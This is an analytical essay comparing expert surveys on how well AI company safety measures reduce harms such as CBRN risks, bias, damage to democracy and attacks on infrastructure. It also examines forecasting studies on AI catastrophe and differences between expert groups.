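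Most of these correlations look low, but the groups are small, so a few people's preferences can move a measure a long way up or down. Even if all five fields had exactly the same tastes, groups of these sizes would correlate at only about 0.4 to 0.55, with the lowest values for pairs that include the eight infrastructure specialists. Democracy and bias specialists chose as similarly as two groups with identical tastes would, and so did AI safety and infrastructure specialists.

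The correlations between democracy specialists and the three fields other than bias are all well below this range, as is the correlation between infrastructure and bias specialists. This fits a loose division between people who study how AI affects citizens and people who study attacks and dangerous capabilities. CBRN specialists don't fit clearly into either group, since their choices were about as close to those of bias specialists as to those of AI safety specialists.

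The division is a reasonable hypothesis, but these figures can't confirm it. If the expected correlation between two groups is 0.4, chance alone could easily produce a correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Even the correlation of 0.04 between infrastructure and democracy specialists is just inside that range.

### What the published results leave out

Uuk and colleagues published results by expert group only for the top-ten votes, not for the ratings of how well each measure would work against each harm. All 76 respondents rated the measures against all four harms, so the ratings for CBRN risks combine the views of 12 specialists with those of 64 people from other fields. By contrast, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), who rated risks instead of measures, mostly rated only the kinds of risk they knew about.

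Sometimes the totals limit how many specialists could have agreed. For instance, 69 of the 76 respondents agreed that incident reports would reduce CBRN risks. Only seven did not, so at least five of the 12 CBRN specialists must have agreed. Usually the totals set no such limit. For example, 55 respondents agreed that incident reports would reduce harm to democracy and 21 did not, so any number of the 13 democracy specialists, from none to all, could have agreed.

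Without the group ratings, it is unclear whether the 12 democracy specialists who did not choose risk thresholds doubted that thresholds work or preferred ten other measures.

The published results also can't separate the effect of a person's field from that of their employer, because they don't show where the people in each field worked. If most of the AI safety specialists worked at non-profits and most of the bias specialists at universities, some of the differences between these groups might be due to their employers. This is somewhat less of a worry because *Towards best practices in AGI safety*, an earlier paper by Schuett and colleagues, compared respondents from AI companies, academia and civil society and found no significant difference on any individual measure.

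## Why a measure is judged to work for some harms and not for others

The ratings for each harm come from all 76 experts, so they don't rely on very small groups, but they mostly reflect views on harms outside the experts' own fields.

### Ratings for each harm

The percentages here combine the "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree" responses in Uuk and colleagues' bar charts. On average across the 27 measures, 70% of respondents agreed that a measure would reduce CBRN risks, compared with 65% for disruption of critical sectors, 57% for bias and 52% for damage to democracy. The order was fairly consistent, with CBRN rated highest or joint highest for 23 of the measures and democracy lowest or joint lowest for 19.

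The table shows the seven measures whose ratings varied most between harms, followed by six that varied less.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability restrictions | 72% | 49% | 75% | 33% |
| Unlearning | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% |
| Input and output filtering | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% |
| Safety drills | 64% | 43% | 63% | 34% |
| Advanced information security | 63% | 49% | 66% | 36% |
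| Know-your-customer screening | 62% | 53% | 70% | 39% |
| Data curation | 51% | 41% | 71% | 66% |
| Third-party audits | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% |
| Incident reports | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% |
| Advanced access for researchers | 75% | 66% | 82% | 80% |
| Whistleblower protections | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% |
| Vetted researcher access | 71% | 68% | 72% | 76% |
| Transparent governance structures | 67% | 61% | 67% | 61% |

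The largest gaps are much too big to be due to chance. For capability restrictions, 57 of the 76 people agreed that the measure would reduce CBRN risks and only 25 agreed that it would reduce bias, so at least 32 must have judged it differently depending on the harm.

"I don't know" answers explain only a little of the low average agreement for democracy. They made up about 13% of the answers for democracy and about 9% for CBRN, while agreement differed by 18 points between the two harms.

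### What makes a harm look tractable

Five properties of a harm would explain most of this pattern. They are inferred from the ratings, and four harms are too few to show which property matters most, especially because CBRN risks have all five.

**Experts are more likely to think a measure will work when people can define the harm and test for it.** A tester can ask a model for help with growing a dangerous virus and have a biologist mark the answers. There is no agreed test for whether a model weakens trust in elections. This matters most for intolerable risk thresholds, because a company can't stop at a threshold it doesn't know how to measure. Among respondents, 78% thought thresholds would work for CBRN risks, but only 51% thought they would work for risks to democracy. Bias is a partial exception. Researchers can measure it by comparing how a system treats different groups, and 79% of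 respondents thought audits would reduce it, but only 54% thought thresholds would. Perhaps they saw no obvious point at which unequal treatment becomes bad enough to halt a model's development.

A measure is judged to work better when the harm needs a rare capability or material. Few customers need to know how to make a pathogen more contagious, so a company can remove or block that ability without losing much business. But many people use these models for persuasive writing, and a company could hardly block it for propagandists alone. This probably explains why capability restrictions scored 26 points lower for democracy than for CBRN.

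**There is a malicious actor to stop.** Customer screening and information security keep a model away from criminals and thieves. But an employer whose hiring software marks down one ethnic group may have no bad intentions and would pass any screening. Fewer than 40% of respondents agreed that either measure would reduce bias. For harm to democracy, agreement was 53% and 49%, between the levels for bias and for harms caused by malicious actors. This makes sense if respondents pictured both hostile governments and ordinary political parties running campaigns.

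**Incident reports are judged to work better for harms that happen as discrete events.** Unlike a gradual loss of trust in newspapers, a power cut happens at a specific time and place, so a company can report it and others can learn from it. For each of the four harms, most respondents agreed that incident reports would work, but the share who agreed strongly was 58% for both CBRN and critical sectors, compared with 36% for democracy and 33% for bias.

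**The harm arises in the model and not only in how people use it.** Skewed training data can make a model biased, so curating the data addresses a cause. Data curation had the largest share of strong agreement (47%) of all the measures rated against bias. Misleading political text is harder to address this way, because the same paragraph could be propaganda in one place and part of a novel in another.

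Bans on high-stakes applications don't fit this account. They restrict what people may use a model for, so one would expect them to work best against harms that arise in use. While 61% agreed that they would protect critical sectors and 55% that they would reduce CBRN risks, only 46% agreed that they would help with democracy and 41% with bias.

Researcher access, whistleblower protections and transparent governance, the measures whose ratings hardly vary, are also alike in that they don't depend on the company knowing in advance what the harm is. A researcher with access to a model can look for racial bias or for knowledge of nerve agents, and an employee can report either. But none of these measures stops a harm directly, because somebody still has to act on what the researcher or employee found.

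### Filtering against each harm

Whether input and output filtering is judged to work depends heavily on the harm. With this measure, an AI company checks what users type and what the model answers in order to block dangerous content.

The filter has a fairly narrow task against CBRN risks (84%). Requests for help making a pathogen use recognisable technical language, and if the filter is too strict, it mostly inconveniences biologists, who could be given separate access by the company. A determined attacker may still disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking parts.

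Filtering is harder for critical sectors (68%). Code that finds a flaw in a power station's software is useful to both the station's security team and an attacker. Both may type the same request, so filtering it correctly would require knowing who sent it.

For democracy (51%), the harm may not be in any single message. Each message in a mass campaign might be polite, legal and even true, so a filter that examines them one at a time would find nothing to block. A filter strict enough to catch political persuasion in general would also stop ordinary campaign volunteers from using the AI to draft leaflets.

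Sixty-six percent of respondents agreed that filtering would reduce bias. Filters can catch slurs and openly prejudiced answers, but they are much worse at catching unequal treatment. Suppose a model scores job applicants out of 100 and gives equally qualified members of two groups average scores of 70 and 65. Every individual score looks normal, and the five-point gap appears only when somebody compares the groups. Respondents may have been thinking of slurs, or they may not have been very confident. Only 24% strongly agreed, about half the share who strongly agreed for CBRN.

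### Biosecurity specialists on epidemics

Biosecurity experts have given the most precise estimates of how well measures work against the harm they study. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled general forecasters on risks from large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots. Participants estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for various hypothetical situations.

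In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert's estimate started at 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. First, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's rules. Second, the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

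By these medians, the two safeguards together would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added, which fits the high ratings for CBRN in the 2024 survey. But the experts' optimism about harm in their own field depends partly on the DNA screening, which happens at a physical bottleneck outside the AI industry and resembles none of the 27 measures on the list.

Such estimates can be wrong. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

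The error went the other way in a later study. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from summer 2025, including a few with biosecurity safeguards removed.

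| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the virologists and those of the superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so it would be unfair to conclude that virologists are bad at forecasting. Still, specialists underestimated how well a model would do on a written test and then overestimated how much models would help beginners with laboratory work.

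Both errors affect judgements about safeguards. If AI adds less risk than the experts assumed, a filter or a screening law has less risk to remove. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters who answered the follow-up survey lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected novices' success rate with AI to rise as models improved, reaching 11% if somebody repeated the trial in 2030.

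### Disinformation specialists on regulation and literacy

For *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 people with recent work on the subject. They contacted 454 candidates directly, about 12% of whom replied, and let them pass the survey on to colleagues. Respondents rated five strategies for effectiveness from 1 to 7 and ranked them from best to worst.

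The strategies were government regulation, digital watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-made content), media literacy, enforcement by online platforms, and technical detection of fakes. The share of respondents who rated each strategy 5 or higher ranged from 63% for detection to 74% for regulation.

Respondents no longer agreed when they had to choose the most and least effective strategies. Regulation received 30% of the votes for "most effective", more than any other strategy, but also 15% of those for "least effective". Media literacy was more divisive, with 26% and 24%. (The paper's summary calls regulation's 15% the highest share of "least effective" votes, but literacy's share was higher.) If the 54 respondents had voted at random, each strategy would have received about 11 votes for "most effective" on average. Regulation received about 16, so its lead is fairly weak.

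The average ranks were also close together, between 2.98 and 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. If every respondent had ranked all five items without ties, the mean of those averages would be exactly 3. It must be higher than that when the lowest is 2.98 and the highest is 3.28, so some respondents probably gave ties or left gaps. The conclusion that respondents didn't agree on an order still seems safe.

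Most respondents thought every measure would help somewhat, although Loth and colleagues had expected one camp to favour technical fixes and another to favour regulation. Part of the reason may be that "disinformation" covers several problems. Respondents considered fake video the greatest threat in politics, text in health and cloned voices in finance, although the differences were mostly too small to be certain. A bank can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but that does nothing about a fabricated medical study.

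AI researchers and developers made up 39% of the sample, and people working on disinformation, fact-checking, journalism or the media made up 26%, so this is also not quite a survey of democracy specialists.

### Bias auditing

There seems to be no survey in which specialists numerically rate a range of measures against bias. There are interviews and a record of systems that changed after an audit. The other fields mostly lack such a record.

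In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), professionals said an effective audit needs to continue after release, because a single check can't show how a system behaves once people are using it. Several said auditing works best when the advisory group includes people with different professional backgrounds and life experiences.

The measure in the 2024 survey was instead an audit before deployment. Respondents rated it highly against bias, at 79%, but the survey did not include repeated audits of systems in use. An employer could build an unfair hiring product with a model that had passed its audit.

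*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes cases in which outsiders found bias after an organisation gave them access. Twitter published the code of its photo-cropping program and offered rewards for finding bias in it. Independent researchers and Twitter staff confirmed that the program was more likely to highlight white faces. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, gave external auditors the data and documents they needed, and the auditors found that an algorithm it used for student grants had a discriminatory effect.

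An audit can also work without the company's cooperation. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), vendors of commercial face analysis improved their systems after an audit publicly reported disparities. Publicity was probably a major reason for the improvements, so an auditor who reports only to the company might achieve less.

People who write in favour of audits naturally choose cases where the audit worked, so these examples don't show how often an audit misses bias, or how often a company reads the report and does nothing. They are still a different kind of evidence from an expert's opinion that a measure should work. They also help explain the 2024 ratings, in which advanced researcher access (80%) and audits (79%) were rated highest for bias. Most of the raters were not bias specialists, but their answers match what has worked in that field.

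### Infrastructure and cybersecurity

There also does not seem to be a survey in which people who run power grids or hospitals rate measures for AI companies. The closest studies cover related questions, and the answers are mostly about what defenders should do.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who work on military affairs, intelligence, cybersecurity and CBRN. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the report, gives the number of respondents as 111. They named speed of response as the most significant gap in defence against AI threats, and agreed that the US government lacks independent capacity to test AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, where three of the 2024 survey's authors work, also supported this project, so the two surveys are not entirely independent.

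Speed matters because AI reduces the time, skill and effort that an attack needs, as the US National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* explains. An AI company can make its own model less helpful to attackers, but it can't install a hospital's security updates.

Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti, in *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, reached a similar division of labour using a different method. They wrote three scenarios of future attacks, interviewed experts about whether these were plausible, and proposed precautions for the organisations under attack. These include more cooperation between industries to make information about threats more accurate. The measure that did best for critical sectors in 2024, incident reports and security information sharing, was similar but made the AI company responsible for the sharing.

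Infrastructure companies can also create cyber risks themselves by adopting AI. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* warns that new AI systems in these companies will bring new cyber threats along with better tools for detecting attacks. Bans on high-stakes applications could keep some of these systems out of control rooms, but the AI company would have to impose the bans.

The time required may be one reason why this field has no equivalent of the biosecurity forecasts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI changes the risk of attacks. Its model of ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment) had ten risk factors. Each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of AI ability, give a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and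 then do a second round. This took weeks or months and covered only the risk. Estimating how much each of 27 measures would reduce that risk would take far longer.

### Does the list favour harms that developers can block?

AI companies would carry out all the measures in the 2024 survey. Democracy may have scored badly because these companies are the wrong organizations to protect it, rather than because its problems are especially hard to solve.

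We can use the ratings to partly check whether the problem is that the list contains too many measures for blocking attackers. If it is, experts should rate those measures low for a harm without attackers and rate the rest reasonably high. The next table gives the average agreement for each family of measures, grouped as in the list of 27 above.

| Family | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias |
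|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before training or release | 71% | 59% | 76% | 61% |
| Outside scrutiny | 72% | 60% | 78% | 73% |
| Limits on the model or its users | 61% | 50% | 68% | 48% |
| Changes to the model itself | 47% | 35% | 59% | 49% |
| Company governance | 69% | 56% | 72% | 54% |
| Reporting to government | 67% | 54% | 68% | 57% |

Bias follows the predicted pattern. It trails CBRN by only 4 points on outside scrutiny but by 20 points on limits on the model or its users. Removing four measures from the list (capability restrictions, customer screening, information security and safety drills) would raise the average for bias from 57% to 61%, while the average for critical sectors would stay at about 64%. These are among the measures on which bias scored worst, so removing them was bound to raise its average. But most of them have little to do with bias, and including them makes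 bias look less tractable than it is.

Democracy doesn't follow the pattern. It scores at least 14 points lower than CBRN in every family, and removing the same four measures raises its average by less than one point, so a different selection of company measures would not have raised it much. Respondents doubted almost everything an AI company might do for democracy. This could be because the remedies lie with schools, broadcasters and election authorities, or because the problem is hard for everybody.

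Most of the five strategies in the disinformation survey involve people outside AI companies, and between 63% and 74% of respondents rated each strategy favourably. The five company measures that did best for democracy in 2024 scored about the same, between 66% and 72%. They are a fairer comparison than democracy's 52% average that year, which includes obscure and unpopular measures such as unlearning. The two surveys used different scales and different people, so the similarity is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that experts have more faith in measures that involve people outside the companies.

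The CBRN ratings are another reason for caution. CBRN got the highest ratings even though the list also left out DNA screening, which biosecurity specialists combined with model safeguards to bring the risk almost back to normal. Leaving out outside remedies therefore doesn't necessarily make a harm look hopeless.

Respondents suggested citizen panels, liability rules and a public safety institute to Uuk and colleagues. All three would give outsiders power over AI companies, though none is specifically a remedy for damage to democracy. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise considered governments, regulators and standards bodies, along with developers, most responsible for addressing AI risks.

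There is good evidence that the list made bias look less tractable, but whether it did the same for harm to democracy is an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to ask the same people to rate company measures and measures such as media literacy and stronger election authorities on one scale, against the same harm.

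## What other surveys find when groups are compared

The only difference between fields that the 2024 survey firmly established was that AI safety specialists were much less interested than the others in assessing a model's risks before training it. Surveys of other people could show whether the remaining differences are real, and could also compare groups that the 2024 survey barely covered, such as company staff.

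Only two of the surveys discussed here covered mitigations. The others covered risks, and a group can be very worried about a harm without favouring any particular measure against it.

### Company staff on rules for companies

The older survey of measures is *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, from 2023. The researchers sent 92 people 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 people replied, rating each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers compared the answers of 25 people from AI companies with those of 13 academics and 13 people from think tanks and non-profits.

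Respondents agreed with almost all the proposals. Only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement, and 98% of respondents supported third-party audits. Company staff agreed the most, even though the rules would apply to their own employers. Their average rating was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia.

The researchers reported that company staff differed significantly from both other groups. That probably overstates the evidence, because their test treated every rating as a separate observation. Their statistic, Mann-Whitney's U, cannot exceed the product of the two group sizes. For 25 company staff and 13 academics the limit would be 325, but the published value is 325,295, so the test must have counted ratings instead of people. Somebody who rates one statement generously is likely to rate the next generously too, so 50 ratings from one person are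 much weaker evidence than 50 ratings from 50 people.

Even if the difference is real, working for an AI company may not be the cause. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 12 worked at AI companies, and 11 of those were at Google DeepMind. The researchers looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, so the respondents from AI companies were probably not typical employees, and others at the same companies might have answered differently.

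The choice of statements could also have raised the companies' scores, because the researchers took many of them from what AI companies were already doing or planning to do. In *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, one of the two reviewers raised this problem. The other wondered whether too many respondents already shared the priorities of the AGI safety field. Both questioned how much agreement with such general statements means, since respondents did not have to consider trade-offs.

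*Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* also objects to the survey paper's conclusion that AI companies need to improve their risk management. The conclusion may well be true, but it is hard to draw from the survey results, because respondents said what companies should do, not what they were doing.

As mentioned earlier, no single statement produced a significant difference between the groups, but with so few people only a very large one would have been detectable. These are some of the wider gaps among the averages that the researchers published:

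| What AI companies should do | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a government body before deploying a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine a model before deployment | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Warn people whom a powerful model will harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
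| Tell other AI companies before deploying a powerful model | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Company staff were the least enthusiastic about telling a government. They were also less enthusiastic about pausing development when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else). Both measures could delay a product. But company staff supported access for rival companies and independent researchers more than anyone else did, so a general dislike of scrutiny doesn't explain their answers.

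### The private sector on thresholds

A later survey had a similar result about notifying the authorities. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts about 98 statements on thresholds, which are points beyond which a company has to do more to reduce risk. A threshold could be a certain level of ability in a model, for example, or a certain amount of computing power used to train it.

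The researchers work at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The group was broader than in 2023. Among those who gave their sector, 26% worked in academia, 24% in the public sector, 22% in the private sector and 21% in civil society.

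The next table shows the five largest differences the researchers reported between the private sector and everyone else, on the same scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement | Private sector | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute thresholds should identify systems that need more scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Models with publicly available weights should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |
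| Companies should tell an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Capability thresholds should depend on what level of risk is unacceptable | −0.08 | 0.70 |

The first statement describes roughly what the AI Act already does. Private-sector respondents were slightly against the idea on average.

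These averages probably come from only 12 people in the private sector and 33 others. Within rounding, every private-sector average is a whole number divided by 12, and every average for the others is a whole number divided by 33. The researchers may have used only respondents who answered every question. They also compared the groups on 98 statements, so a few sizeable gaps would have appeared by chance. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that even the clearest gaps are of borderline significance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

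The gap over notification is more believable than the rest because it matches the 2023 result. In both surveys, industry respondents rated notifying a public authority at about 0.5 on average, while the other groups averaged 1.0 or more. Industry respondents mildly supported the idea, and the other groups supported it more strongly. The surveys are not fully independent, since Jonas Schuett was the lead author of both. Also, "the private sector" includes many firms that don't develop AI models. Still, this is the closest thing to a repeated difference between groups over a measure.

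Respondents agreed more about outside checks. In the thresholds survey, the statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and the one with the least was that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). Almost every respondent in the 2023 survey supported third-party audits, and audits ranked first in the 2024 survey. None of this shows that audits work. The 2024 researchers also built their list partly from the 2023 one.

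### What specialists rate as severe and what everybody worries about

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about AI risks between September and November 2025. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran it as a three-round Delphi study, in which respondents saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included university researchers, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. Only nine said they worked at a leading AI company.

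The experts judged 24 risks in two ways. First, they rated the severity of the risks they said they had expertise in. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Later, everyone saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

An outcome counts as "catastrophic" here if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a worldwide collapse of democracy or a global loss of privacy. An expert who gives a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe may therefore be thinking mostly about financial losses.

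The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order is not meaningful.

The experts' top concerns were partly different. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). The panel had no strong shared priority, since even the most popular choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everybody had picked three at random.

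Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity. The two rankings came from different questions, and while the whole panel could choose overreliance as a concern, only the roughly 41% who claimed expertise in it could rate its severity. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that specialists take this risk less seriously than other people do.

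The researchers suggest that some risks may seem more vivid to people outside the field, or that the severity scale may have left out something people care about. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, because the scale's ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to the environment, did not include loneliness, dependence or the loss of skills. An expert worried about these would have struggled to record that concern.

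The specialist groups also overlapped. People made 2,296 claims of expertise across the 24 groups, an average of more than eight areas each. The 2024 survey put each person in one field, but here the same person could rate discrimination, cyberattacks and environmental harm. The largest group, for lack of transparency, had 163 people, and the smallest, for environmental harm, had 34.

This makes risks harder to compare. The researchers warn that people may be especially concerned about the areas they know. If the 34 experts on environmental harm are more worried about it than the rest of the panel would be, it will look worse relative to a risk whose raters were less worried. Partly different groups rated each risk, and the study does not compare those groups.

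The paper and its supplement list the experts' employers, regions and areas of expertise, but they don't report results by group. The researchers have put their data online, and if the files connect answers with backgrounds, readers could easily check whether experts on overreliance chose it as a top concern more often than other experts did. The first round would give the fairest comparison of ratings, because the experts' ratings could converge once they had seen what others thought.

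Some of the written comments reflect the respondents' professional backgrounds. One respondent, drawing on experience at a company that deploys AI, argued that such companies are primarily responsible for protecting users' privacy because they choose which data to collect, how long to keep it and which model to send it to. This expert assigned the main responsibility to their own side of the industry, so people don't always use their professional knowledge to shift blame.

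### Can mitigations reduce some risks more than others?

The MIT researchers had the experts rate the severity of the risks under two scenarios, but did not ask about individual measures. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no further AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

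| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Reduction as a share of the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations. All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

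The researchers say their design can't show that the risks with the biggest falls are the most tractable, because a risk that starts higher has further to fall. If mitigations halved every risk, one that started at 20% would fall by ten percentage points and one that started at 8% would fall by four, although the mitigations worked equally well against both. The researchers add that mitigations may already be under way for some of the risks with large falls.

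The last column shows each fall divided by its starting point, which removes the simplest part of this problem. By that measure, the experts seem to have thought mitigations would do more about competition between developers than about concentration of power. But the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the starting figure on concentration of power runs from 12% to 25%.

The result for competition is also a little odd. A race is partly a failure to take sensible precautions, so an expert told to assume that everyone makes sensible efforts may have assumed that much of the race would not happen.

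The researchers also described the mitigations in a single sentence to avoid tying the experts to one set of policies, so one expert may have imagined audits and another a tax on data centres. The 2024 survey specified the measures but limited them to what AI companies could do.

The experts' comments help explain why some risks stayed high. They wrote that large models would keep using energy, that inequality is deeply rooted in the economy, and that the companies developing AI are best placed to profit from it. The researchers conclude that technical safeguards on models cannot solve these problems, and they point to competition policy and worker protections instead. The 27 measures in the 2024 survey included no such policies, and its four harms did not include environmental harm or unemployment.

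### Specialists and superforecasters on catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its first large comparison of specialists and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, which Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological and nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading one another.

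The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The gap was not limited to AI, since specialists in biological and nuclear risks also gave higher chances of extinction from the dangers they study than the superforecasters did. This may be because people who already worry about a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, rather than because studying it makes them worry.

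The institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. By the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20% in the worried group and about 0.1% among the sceptics. The two sides understood each other's arguments fairly well, so ignorance of those arguments was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

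Superforecasters are not generally relaxed about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. One question was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

| Group | Median probability |
|---|---|
| AI experts | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 70% |
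| General public | 35% |

Here the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. The two groups agreed about timing, and both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Both also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In 2022 the two groups disagreed about extinction, which has no precedent, but they seem to agree much more about accidents and attacks of a more familiar size.

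The Delphi panel's estimates also look high next to the 2026 forecasts. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would ever cause an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, and a one-in-four chance that such an event would come by 2031 if it came at all. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was a million.

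The two questions differ, because the Delphi panel could count many small losses that add up to $100 billion, as well as harm to democracy or privacy. But the comparison suggests that a panel's estimates depend heavily on how researchers recruit people and word the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that its experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do.

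The specialists' higher estimates may also be less accurate. When virologists and superforecasters predicted the result of the laboratory trial described earlier, the superforecasters came closer. But that was one trial, and nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100.

People's expectations of AI's capabilities can affect their risk estimates nearly as much as the group they belong to. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow future and 10% in the rapid one. This is a fivefold difference, compared with about eightfold between the extinction estimates AI specialists and superforecasters gave in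 2022.

Two fields could disagree about risk mainly because one expects faster progress. Neither the 2024 survey nor the Delphi study included a question on how capable respondents thought AI would become.

### AI researchers and the public

Most of these panels consisted of people who study risk. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London instead surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Few named existential risk as a main concern, and the researchers were more optimistic about AI than the British public.

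This need not contradict the higher estimates from other surveys. In *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, and the median answer to most versions of the question was 5%. Someone can give such an outcome a 5% chance and still name misinformation or fraud first when asked what worries them. In the Delphi study, the choice of question had a similar but smaller effect on overreliance, which ranked differently when experts estimated severity than when they chose their top concerns.

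The public's answers also depend on the question, so no group is simply "more worried about AI" than another. In the 2026 forecasts, the public thought a major AI-driven harm was much less likely than experts did, but in the British comparison they were less optimistic about AI than researchers were. Both can be true if people expect few large disasters but little benefit for themselves.

### How rarely anyone has compared measures by field

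| Survey | What people judged | Groups with separate published results |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* | 50 measures | AI companies, academia, civil society |
| The 2024 survey of 76 experts | 27 measures | Five fields |
| Schuett and colleagues | 98 statements about thresholds | Private sector, everybody else |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 24 risks | None |
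| The 2022 forecasting tournament | Chances of extinction and other disasters | Specialists, superforecasters |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Chances of major harms | AI experts, superforecasters, the public |

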